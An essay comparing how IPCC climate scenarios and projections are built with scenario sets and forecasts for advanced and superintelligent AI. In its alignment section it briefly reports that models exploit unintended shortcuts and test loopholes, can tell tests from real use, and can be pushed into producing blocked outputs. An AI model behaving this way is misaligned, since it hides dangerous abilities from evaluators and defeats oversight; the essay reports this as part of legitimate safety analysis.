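# IPCC climate projections compared with predictions about superintelligent AI

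## The comparison and the terms it needs

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is a one-sentence open letter whose signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from new technology, released the letter on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Development would stay banned until it had strong buy-in from the public and scientists had reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

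The condition about consensus requires a scientific judgment on machines that nobody has built. Climate science is probably the best-known field in which researchers agree on statements about the future and governments base negotiations on them. Climate researchers reach this agreement using scenarios, models built on physics, and records of past climates. It is much less clear whether AI researchers have, or could get, anything equivalent.

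### The Statement and its condition

The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures by November 2025, and the institute counted 71,390 by July 2026. The signatories agree that nobody should build superintelligence yet, but they may disagree about what would make it safe.

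Polls can roughly measure public buy-in. In a US poll that the institute released with the letter, 64% of respondents said that developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

The condition about scientists is easy to misquote. Bloomberg reported that the ban would last until the technology "can be deployed safely", but the signed text reads "will be done". Even if a safe design existed, a company in a hurry might not use it. Read strictly, the condition therefore covers what developers will do as well as what is technically possible.

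The letter also doesn't define a level of risk that would count as safe, or name a body that would declare the consensus reached. Its signatories seem to have different standards for safety. In Hardin, Russell describes the proposal as a requirement for "adequate safety measures" and not a ban in the usual sense. On the same page, Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard most engineers couldn't promise to meet even for simple equipment.

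The answer could affect major policy decisions, such as whether to ban the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty for such a ban. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit anyone from training an AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Some models in use in 2025 were trained with four or five times that many. Scher and colleagues write that the halt could last for decades.

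### What the IPCC does

The projections often credited to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) come from research published by other scientists. The panel does no research, runs no models and takes no measurements (IPCC, 2024). Its authors read the published research and judge how far to trust it. They cited more than 66,000 sources in the Sixth Assessment Report. They use a fixed vocabulary to state their confidence in their findings, based on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees.

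Two United Nations bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set up the panel in 1988, and it now has 195 members. Hundreds of scientists write the reports as volunteers, and thousands more review the drafts (IPCC, 2024). The authors may present projections under different scenarios and discuss what governments could do, but they do not tell governments what to do or certify any amount of warming as safe. The nearest thing in the IPCC's *Glossary* is "reasons for concern", a framework that groups risks from different sectors to help people judge what level of climate change may be dangerous.

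AI already has assessments roughly like the IPCC's. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises existing research with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. Like the IPCC, it makes no specific policy recommendations. The United Nations (2026) has since released a preliminary report from its own scientific panel. The assessing body is easier to copy than the research it relies on, because a panel that runs no models can only assess those that others have run. For the future course of AI, Bengio and colleagues drew on scenarios from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Climate assessments depend on projections, which are neither scenarios nor forecasts.

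### Scenario, projection and forecast

The IPCC defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces such as technology and prices. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A projection is what would happen if a given scenario came about: a possible future course of some quantity, which researchers usually compute with a model. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, with no scenario assumed. (For climate, the IPCC uses "prediction" and "forecast" interchangeably.)

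Suppose an engineer calculates that the middle of a road bridge would sag by twelve centimetres if loaded lorries were parked nose to tail in both lanes. The parked lorries are the scenario, and the twelve centimetres are the projection. A forecast would be a guess at tomorrow's traffic, which the engineer has not made. The calculation can still be right if the lorries never come, but it is wrong if they do come and the bridge sags by thirty centimetres.

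To turn a set of projections into a forecast, someone has to assign a probability to each scenario, which the scientists who design the climate scenarios decline to do. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) present the newest set in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They give no probabilities because they think such numbers require choices and subjective judgments that researchers in the field do not widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they admit that plausibility is also a subjective judgment.

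Public argument about superintelligence mixes these kinds of statement. Hardin reports that leading experts expect such systems in less than ten years, which is a forecast. The title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Scher and colleagues take as their starting point, is a projection, because it is conditional and can be true even if nobody ever builds superintelligence. The book argues that superintelligence made with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. A climate scientist would ask which model produced a claim of that form and how well that model had done on cases with a known outcome. It isn't obvious how to answer those questions for AI.

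### Superintelligence, alignment and the systems of 2026

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how many cognitive tasks they cover. The note above the Statement, on the page that people signed, uses "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin uses the much weaker "most cognitive tasks". A system that wrote better software and proofs than anyone alive but could not run a small shop for a month might meet Hardin's definition but would not meet the note's. Scher and colleagues also distinguish superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems at human level across all cognitive domains and expect to come earlier.

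The AI systems of 2026 have some of the abilities in the definition and lack others. In February Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians, and could answer expert-level science questions. The same systems struggled to count the objects in an image, reason about physical space and recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

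Bengio and colleagues call this profile "jagged". A system with such gaps is not superintelligent, however good it is at mathematics. But these systems are improving fast enough that a list of what they cannot do goes out of date quickly. Within a year, the programming jobs that AI agents could reliably finish went from ones that take a person under ten minutes to some that take about half an hour.

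An AI system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend, and a system can become much more able without becoming any better aligned. Scher and colleagues think alignment is hard partly because a modern AI model's behaviour comes from an automated training process rather than from engineers writing it line by line. This process sets the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Researchers can sometimes pick out features in the weights that go with particular inputs or outputs, but no one can say with certainty why a model made a given choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training. The paper also notes that users can still get existing models to produce what developers try to block, and that these models exploit shortcuts nobody intended.

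Scher and colleagues seem right to offer all this as a set of intuitions rather than a full defence of their view. Failures in present models are good evidence that nobody has solved alignment so far, but weaker evidence about whether anyone will. AI researchers also face a problem that climate scientists do not, since models, unlike the atmosphere, can behave differently when measured. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

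### The four links

Climate researchers get from an assumption about society to a range of temperatures in four steps. For example, the assumption in Medium, one of the new scenarios, is that governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025.

Research teams have to convert the scenario into numbers before a climate model can use it. They use integrated assessment models, which link the economy to energy and land use, to turn "policies frozen in 2025" into an emissions path up to 2100. The teams have built on the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines of population, economy and politics. The teams' output goes to CMIP7, the current round of a project in which modelling groups run the same experiments.

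Each group then feeds the emissions into its own climate model. The IPCC describes a climate model as a representation of the climate system based on the physical, chemical and biological properties of its components. The result is a projection of how much the climate would warm if the world followed the Medium path. The groups get different results because their models differ.

Researchers test the models against records to find out how reliable those answers are. They run a model over past years, which is called a hindcast, and compare the results with instrument measurements. They can also test it against paleoclimate, the climates before there were instruments, which they reconstruct from tree rings, corals, sediments and ice. These tests apply only to the model, so a good hindcast is no reason to think that governments will freeze their policies.

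Finally, IPCC authors weigh the model results and other evidence, then give an assessed range of warming for the scenario, with a level of confidence. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect their seven scenarios to run from around 1.5 to almost 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, compared with 1850–1900. Most of that spread comes from what people might do about emissions, so improving the models would not shrink it. The range within a single scenario comes largely from what scientists don't know about the climate, so better models and records can narrow it.

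| Link | In climate work | What to look for with superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Paths for emissions and land use | Paths for computing power and methods, and for who builds what under which rules |
| Model | A simulation, from physical laws, of how the climate responds | A way to work out how a superintelligent system would behave from how developers built and trained it |
| Test against records | Hindcasts of the measured past and of paleoclimate | Past cases with known outcomes, close enough to superintelligence to expose a bad model |
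| Assessed range | Warming for each scenario, with a level of confidence | The chance of catastrophe for each scenario, in a range that most specialists accept |

The first question is what, if anything, could fill the right-hand column. The second is whether a completed column would support a safety verdict, meaning a judgment that the chance of catastrophe from building the system is below an accepted limit. Even a perfect model would not settle the second question. An engineer who knows that a bridge deck sags twelve centimetres under a full load of lorries still needs to know how much sag the steel can take, and needs some reason to believe that nobody will drive anything heavier onto it.

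## How climate scenarios are built and revised

Climate researchers start a scenario with a story about society and finish it with a table of emissions for every year to 2100. Climate models use only the table as input. Most of the judgment and controversy comes in the steps that produce the table.

### From a storyline to tonnes of carbon dioxide

The story comes from one of the five SSPs. SSP1 is a world that turns to sustainability, SSP2 one where present trends broadly continue, SSP3 one of rival regions, SSP4 one of inequality, and SSP5 one that grows rich on coal, oil and gas. Each has its own figures for population and economic output, plus assumptions about technology and how well countries cooperate. Researchers updated the figures in 2024. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reports in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) that the new SSP2 has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion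 more than the original. Income per person in 2100 is 10–25% lower than before in most of the SSPs.

A standard identity, named after the energy economist Yoichi Kaya, helps to show what is still missing at this point:

CO2 from energy = population × income per person × energy used per dollar of income × CO2 per unit of energy

The SSP supplies the first two factors. An integrated assessment model calculates the other two from assumptions about technology costs and government policy. If a carbon tax makes coal power more expensive than wind power, for example, the model adds more wind farms and the last factor falls. The models also estimate emissions from farming and forests, and emissions of gases other than carbon dioxide (CO2). In Medium, the scenario that freezes climate policies at their 2025 level, net emissions in 2100 are 34 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, or about 3.4 tonnes per person,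 compared with roughly five today.

Scenarios that share an SSP can have different emissions. Four of the seven new scenarios use SSP2 and differ mainly in climate policy. Different SSPs can also lead to similar emissions. Modelling teams tried both SSP3 and SSP5 as the basis for the highest scenario and got similar results. They chose SSP3 because adapting to warming would be harder in its fragmented world, which makes it more useful for studying severe risks.

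Van Vuuren and colleagues asked the teams for several numerical versions of each scenario. A working group of modellers then picked one version of each, called the marker, to run in the climate models. They cannot run every version because a full climate simulation ties up a supercomputer. More than 30 modelling centres will take part in this round, according to *Guest post* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The seven markers come from seven different integrated assessment models, so some of the difference between two scenarios may reflect the choice of model rather than the scenarios' storylines.

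Finally, the teams adjust each path to start from measured emissions, which are those of 2023 for this set. The previous set used measurements only up to 2015, so the first five years of its projections had already passed by the time the climate runs finished in 2020.

The process took about three years. It began with a workshop in Reading in June 2023, which about 40 scientists attended in person and another 40 online, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. The IPCC does not run this process. Van Vuuren told McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, that the organisers treated the IPCC's input like any other review comment.

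### Four families of scenarios

The new scenarios are the fourth family used in IPCC reports since 2000. The first, SRES, was named after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* of 2000 and was used in the assessments of 2001 and 2007. Four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) followed in 2011. The number in each name is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, so RCP8.5 ends with an extra 8.5 watts per square metre. People often mistake these numbers for degrees of warming.

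From 2017, researchers combined the forcing levels with the new storylines (SSPs), under names such as SSP5-8.5. The CMIP7 scenarios still use the SSPs, but their names describe the emissions, from High to Very Low.

Projected warming under the highest scenario had barely changed until this year. Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each family through the same simple climate model. The first three all reached between 4.6 and 4.9 °C of warming in 2100, while the new High scenario reaches 3.3 °C.

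### The seven scenarios of 2026

The ScenarioMIP team, which designs the scenarios for CMIP, released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. The table gives Hausfather's figures for the scenarios. The warming column shows the median and, in brackets, the range covering 90% of results from 841 versions of the simple model. The full climate models will produce their own estimates.

| Scenario | Assumption | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 (°C above 1850–1900) |
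|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy; emissions as high as plausible | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High to mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium to 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
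| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5 °C by more, then large removals bring it down | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5 °C by as little as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

The bottom of the range has risen slightly. The lowest scenario in the previous set, SSP1-1.9, assumed that the world would start cutting emissions fast in 2020, which did not happen. The new lowest scenario, Very Low, therefore allows about 310 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2024 to 2100, compared with 110 billion in SSP1-1.9. Warming in Very Low peaks at around 1.8 °C in mid-century and then falls.

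Earlier scenario families included baselines, which assume no climate policy. Researchers used them to measure what a given policy would achieve. The CMIP7 designers dropped baselines, and their scenarios start from present policies and explore what happens if governments keep, strengthen or weaken them. The Medium scenario includes only policies that governments are implementing, so it leaves out national pledges and net-zero targets with no legislation behind them. This makes it a clear benchmark for new policies. But researchers can't use the new set to measure what climate policy has achieved so far, because it no longer includes a scenario without climate policy.

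The other large change is that CMIP7 models that can simulate the carbon cycle take in CO2 emissions and calculate how much CO2 stays in the air. In earlier rounds, a separate model converted emissions into concentrations, and every climate model used the same concentrations. The projected ranges will probably widen, since they now include uncertainty about how much carbon the oceans and plants will absorb. But a model's simulated CO2 can drift from the measured record. Van Vuuren and colleagues chose not to correct this drift, and want modelling groups to report it as a sign of how well each model works. The change covers only CO2, and the models still receive set concentrations of methane and other long-lived greenhouse gases.

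The scenarios at both ends of the range push against physical limits. In High, the world burns more fossil fuel than today's proven reserves contain, which would require new discoveries, higher prices or better extraction. In Low-to-Negative, the world removes 2,360 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air by 2150, about sixty years of emissions at today's rate. Roughly 1,750 billion tonnes of that would go underground. Hausfather compares this with a published estimate of 1,460 billion tonnes for prudent storage, although that estimate's range extends to 2,710 billion.

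### The retirement of SSP5-8.5

SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor RCP8.5 were the highest-emission scenarios in climate research for about 15 years. In SSP5-8.5, the world emits around 7,600 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2024 and 2100, twice as much as in the High scenario. Annual emissions reach 126 billion tonnes by the end of the century, compared with 55 billion in High, and warming in Hausfather's runs is 4.7 °C, versus 3.3 °C in High.

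Van Vuuren and colleagues write that emissions this high "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the introduction of climate policy, and the recent trend in emissions. The main issue is coal. In RCP8.5, coal use increases fivefold by 2100, partly to make liquid fuel for vehicles once oil runs short. Actual coal use has been roughly flat since 2013.

Emissions in High are also lower than in SSP3-7.0, the second-highest scenario in the old set. The paper does not explicitly call SSP3-7.0 implausible, but it must be if High is the upper limit of plausible emissions. Extreme warming is still a risk under High, because temperatures keep rising after 2100 and have about a 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150.

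Climate scientists disagree about how much of the drop from RCP8.5 to Medium reflects real progress. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster tried to estimate this by comparing Medium with the average of the no-policy scenarios in the database behind the last IPCC assessment. That average reaches about 3.5 °C in 2100, and the provisional version of Medium reached 2.8 °C, so they credited technology and policy with the 0.7 °C difference. The other 1 °C of the 1.7 °C gap between RCP8.5 and Medium exists because RCP8.5 was always far above the no-policy average. With the final figure of 2.9 °C for Medium, the part credited to technology and policy falls to 0.6 °C.

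The estimate of progress depends heavily on the starting point. *An assessment of current policy scenarios over the 21st century* puts the median no-policy scenario from the time of RCP8.5 at about 4 °C, which would raise the estimate from 0.7 °C to 1.1 °C. The database average is probably a little low, as Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge, because some of its scenarios already include falling clean-energy costs. But if the old baselines assumed too much coal use from the start, real progress was smaller. The 0.7 °C estimate is reasonable, but it can't be very precise because nobody can observe the world without climate policy.

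The dispute over how scientists used the scenario is older and more heated. The developers of RCP8.5 picked it to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. Many later papers nevertheless called it "business as usual", as if the world would follow it without further action. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. They blamed this practice on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who make scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

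The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr and the energy researcher Justin Ritchie made the much more serious accusation, in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), that the field had misused scenarios for more than a decade. They attributed this partly to different disciplines wanting different things from the same scenarios, which led researchers to confuse pathways meant for exploring extremes with pathways meant for judging policy. In *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (2021), published in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, they called the misuse "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity" of the century so far. A reply in the same magazine, *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, called that charge "wildly off base".

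The two camps also disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible. Hausfather and Peters think it became less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper. In an essay for AEI, a Washington think tank, Pielke objected that this account credits policy with correcting a flaw that was there from the beginning. He relied on 2017 work by Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi, who doubted that the world has enough recoverable coal for such a scenario.

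But the flaw was probably harder to see in 2011. In the previous decade, global CO2 emissions had grown by 30% and coal use by nearly 50%. Pielke himself had worried about the opposite error in 2008, when he and two colleagues criticised baseline scenarios for assuming too much automatic progress towards clean energy, an assumption they called "optimistic at best and unachievable at worst".

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in a 2020 paper, summarised by TABLE, a research platform on food systems. They showed that it matched total emissions from 2005 to 2020 better than the other three RCPs did, and they thought it was a good match for current and stated policies up to 2050. These matches are weak support for using RCP8.5 to describe 2100, because the four pathways are close together in their early years and most of RCP8.5's enormous growth in coal comes later. McSweeney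 and colleagues point out that annual emissions have tracked RCP4.5 more closely than RCP8.5 over the past decade.

Few people now dispute that RCP8.5 was misused. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the scenario as business as usual. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke says that tens of thousands of studies based on the old scenarios need careful reconsideration. That seems right for studies that presented their results as the expected future. But a study of what 4 °C of warming would do to wheat harvests is as sound as before, because it never depended on whether 4 °C was likely.

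In May 2026 President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted that its RCP8.5 projections were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission and had not produced the scenario. But papers had treated RCP8.5 as a forecast for years, so it is not surprising that its critics judged it as one.

### Plausible, but with no probability

The designers of the new set assign no probabilities, but they expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those between them, because they built those two at the edges of what they judge plausible. They leave any further estimate of likelihood to other researchers, and they warn that the real future could fall outside the set.

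The upper limit of what scenario designers consider plausible can change quickly. When the final model results replaced the provisional figures from April, total fossil CO2 in the High scenario fell by about a fifth, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes by Pielke's count. In 2022 the IPCC wrote that high-end scenarios had become much less likely but could not be ruled out. In 2026 the scenario designers ruled out one of them, SSP5-8.5.

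An explicit rule would make judgments about plausibility easier to check. Pielke, Burgess and Ritchie (2022) counted a scenario as plausible if the growth of its fossil and industrial emissions passed a set test, and found that the plausible scenarios led to 2–3 °C of warming by 2100. Other researchers can repeat such a test, although someone still has to choose the threshold.

The scenarios all assume that climate change does no damage. Harvests, economies and energy use in High develop as if the planet were not 3.3 °C warmer. Van Vuuren and colleagues left out damage on purpose, because other researchers will use the climate results to calculate it and would count it twice if the emissions already allowed for it. The integrated assessment models also cover only some kinds of damage, so including those would give a partial and rather arbitrary picture. As a result, all the scenarios are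 plausible only on the assumption of no damage, which matters most for High. A world badly hurt by warming might burn less fuel because it was poorer, or might bring back the policies it had dropped.

The refusal to give probabilities goes back at least to SRES, which said that no scenario in its set was the most likely. The Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that this was a mistake because governments need to know how likely serious warming is before they can decide how much to spend on preventing it. He thought that if the experts didn't give probabilities, the people using the scenarios would make up their own with less knowledge.

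Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, replied in *Nature* that July. They argued that the probabilities used in natural science don't carry over to human choices. Scientists can measure a physical quantity repeatedly, but the century will happen only once, and its emissions depend on decisions that affect each other and that nobody has made yet. They feared that probabilities from experts would look like knowledge and hide how uncertain everyone was.

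Schneider was right about the users. Within weeks, Wigley and Raper (2001) published probabilities for future warming in *Science*. They quoted the SRES statement that there was no best guess, then treated all 35 scenarios as equally likely. Equal weighting is not neutral, because the results depend on which scenarios are in the set. If the SRES had included a few more scenarios with heavy coal use, the calculated odds of severe warming would have risen without any change in the world. Using RCP8.5 as "business as usual" also weighted the scenarios, but less carefully, by putting nearly all the weight on one.

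It's less clear that the experts could have supplied good probabilities. In the late 2000s and early 2010s, many researchers thought existing policies would lead to about 4 °C of warming by 2100. The median estimate in Hausfather's review of recent studies is 2.7 °C. Probabilities from the earlier period would have centred on an estimate that fell by more than a degree in about 15 years, partly because governments and companies changed course. Experts still disagree. In a survey that Hausfather cites, 58% of the IPCC authors who answered saw at least an even chance of reaching 3 °C by 2100. Leaving out probabilities avoids false precision, but anyone, including climate scientists, can still have probabilities in mind.

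### What makes the set usable

Researchers can use these scenarios despite this disagreement because a climate model takes only a few inputs from them: amounts of CO2 and other greenhouse gases, amounts of air pollutants such as sulphur and soot, and maps of land use. The reasons behind the emissions are not an input. CO2 mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from a power station in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from a lorry in Brazil, whether the scenario is SSP3 or SSP5. Van Vuuren and colleagues therefore call their storylines illustrative, and expect other researchers to combine the climate results with quite different accounts of society. Soot, sulphur and land use are partial exceptions, because their effects depend on where they occur, and climate models still give different results for those regional effects.

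People also already measure these inputs. Researchers estimate the world's CO2 emissions every year and can compare the new figure with each scenario's path, so they could see actual emissions diverging from RCP8.5 within about a decade of its publication. A scenario's temperature projection can hold even if its social and economic assumptions are wrong. High's assumptions about nationalism, trade barriers and the price of solar panels may turn out to be wrong, but if the world still emitted 3,820 billion tonnes of CO2 by 2100, with similar amounts of the other gases, the projection of about 3.3 °C would still apply.

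## Scenario sets for advanced AI

Dozens of modelling groups run the same climate scenarios, but AI researchers have no comparable set. The nearest equivalent is the OECD's set of four classes of AI progress up to 2030, published in February 2026. A survey from the Forecasting Research Institute uses a similar set of three. Both sets describe how capable AI might become, but include almost nothing about how a highly capable system would behave.

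### The OECD's four classes

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed evidence up to October 2025, extrapolated past trends and interviewed nine technical experts, including Bengio and Russell, who both signed the Statement on Superintelligence. An OECD expert group then reviewed the scenarios.

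Like the designers of the climate scenarios, Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities. Their interviewees mostly expected something in the range of Progress Slows and Progress Continues, but had little confidence in their predictions. Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of the four scenarios.

Each class has two measures. The first is a score from 1 to 5 on each of nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. The second is task length, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks that AI finishes at least half the time. For software, Hobbs and colleagues started from 137 minutes and a doubling time of seven months, then applied a different rule in each class.

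| Class | AI systems in 2030 | Rule for task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much like those of 2025 | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Useful assistants for clearly defined tasks | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
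| Progress Continues | Able to do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Doubling every seven months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress Accelerates | Equal to or better than people at most or all cognitive work | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The days in the table seem to be full 24-hour days, because Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes. If so, 24 days is 576 hours, or about fourteen 40-hour weeks.

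Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the last row "relatively arbitrary", and the result depends heavily on it. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7), so even an infinite number of them would take only 70 months (7 ÷ 0.1), and the formula gives tasks of unlimited length by about 2031. If each doubling took 30% less time, Progress Accelerates would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it would arrive in 2034. They don't extrapolate beyond month-long tasks, because they think task length stops being a useful measure there.

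The OECD worked with Bengio and colleagues to include the four classes in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report describes each class, the path that leads to it and its historical analogue, but leaves out the scores and the table of task lengths. Bengio and colleagues use the classes to show how wide a range of futures governments should plan for. An IPCC report would also include model results for each scenario.

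### The classes in December 2026

The Progress Stalls scenario already looks wrong as a description of 2030. In it, AI levels off soon after 2025, when it can complete software tasks of about four hours and has some ability in university-level mathematics. By late 2026, AI systems could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the two big open problems in optimisation.

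The Remote Labor Index is evidence against even the variant of Hobbs and colleagues' Progress Stalls in which AI gets much better at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but not at much else. The index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for the company's newest model.

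Progress Slows also fits poorly with what has happened so far. In it, AI systems reach researcher-level reasoning in mathematics by 2030, but real systems did so more than three years early. Progress could still slow or stop, and Hobbs and colleagues mention a possible plateau after 2027. But AI would then level off well above what either class describes, at least for work on a computer. The predictions about robots and learning on the job could still turn out right.

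The Progress Continues scenario fits best so far. However, AI systems in 2026 are not yet highly reliable on long professional tasks, as the scenario describes. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task taken from Epoch's own work.

The evidence on the Progress Accelerates scenario is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But the models in Epoch's research tasks reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the key findings, which is a serious weakness if AI is to speed up AI research.

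### What the OECD set lacks

The climate scenarios run to 2100 and the OECD classes to 2030. A short horizon is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it means the OECD classes do not cover a superintelligence built in 2035.

A more basic difference is that emissions cause warming, while the OECD's scores and task lengths describe a result. Climate researchers could define a scenario as "3 °C of warming by 2100", but that would fix in advance the warming a climate model is meant to calculate. Such a scenario would still be useful for studying harvests, and the OECD classes could similarly be the starting point for a model of how capable AI affects the world. However, it's hard to see how a creativity score of 4 could be used in that model's equations.

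Nobody seems to run models on the OECD classes. Researchers who need a path for AI can make their own. For example, *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) presents a climate-economy model called DICE-AI, which draws on earlier estimates of how much AI raises productivity. In a cautious case, AI raises productivity by 0.265% over a decade. That figure doesn't correspond to any OECD class, so the results are hard to compare with those of other studies.

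Each class also covers several possible causes. Progress might stall because making models larger stops improving them, because investors pull out, or because governments intervene. Some of these worlds would be safer than others. If the methods had reached their limit, nobody could easily go further, but a company that broke a government ban might restart progress within months.

Superintelligence appears only in a variant of the Progress Accelerates scenario. Hobbs and colleagues score this variant "above 5" on seven abilities and 5 on the two physical ones. Their scale has no levels above 5, so "above 5" could mean slightly better than the best humans or vastly better. They say such a system might do human tasks faster or more accurately, or do tasks that no human can. Their description doesn't cover whether it would do what people asked.

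In the main version of Progress Accelerates, AI systems work towards broad strategic goals and revise them when circumstances change. People worried about superintelligence would want to know what the revised goals might be and whether humans could overrule them. A few individual scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, describe how such systems might behave, but researchers have no shared set of these scenarios.

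### What economists disagree about

A scenario set is most useful when people disagree mainly about which scenario will happen. If they also disagree about each scenario's effects, agreeing on one resolves little of their disagreement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) measured both kinds of disagreement for the US economy.

The researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. The researchers contacted almost 4,900 experts, most of whom did not take part, and only two of the 69 economists came from their list of well-known economists.

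Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can also run a business as well as a competent chief executive, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

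On average, the economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Their median forecasts for annual growth over the five years to 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, because they thought that businesses would take decades to adopt the technology and that power and chips would be scarce.

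Karger and colleagues then split up the variance of the forecasts, which measures how widely they spread. They used a standard identity:

total variance = average variance within a scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They further split each part into the uncertainty that each economist expressed and the disagreement between economists. The table shows the results for growth but does not split the between-scenario part.

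| Source of the spread | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Differences between scenarios | 5.1% | 5.3% |

Disagreement among the economists about which level of AI is coming accounts for only 0.3% of the total variance in their growth forecasts (last row). It would account for all their disagreement if they agreed on what each level of AI would do to growth. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the variance and differences between scenarios for less than 4%.

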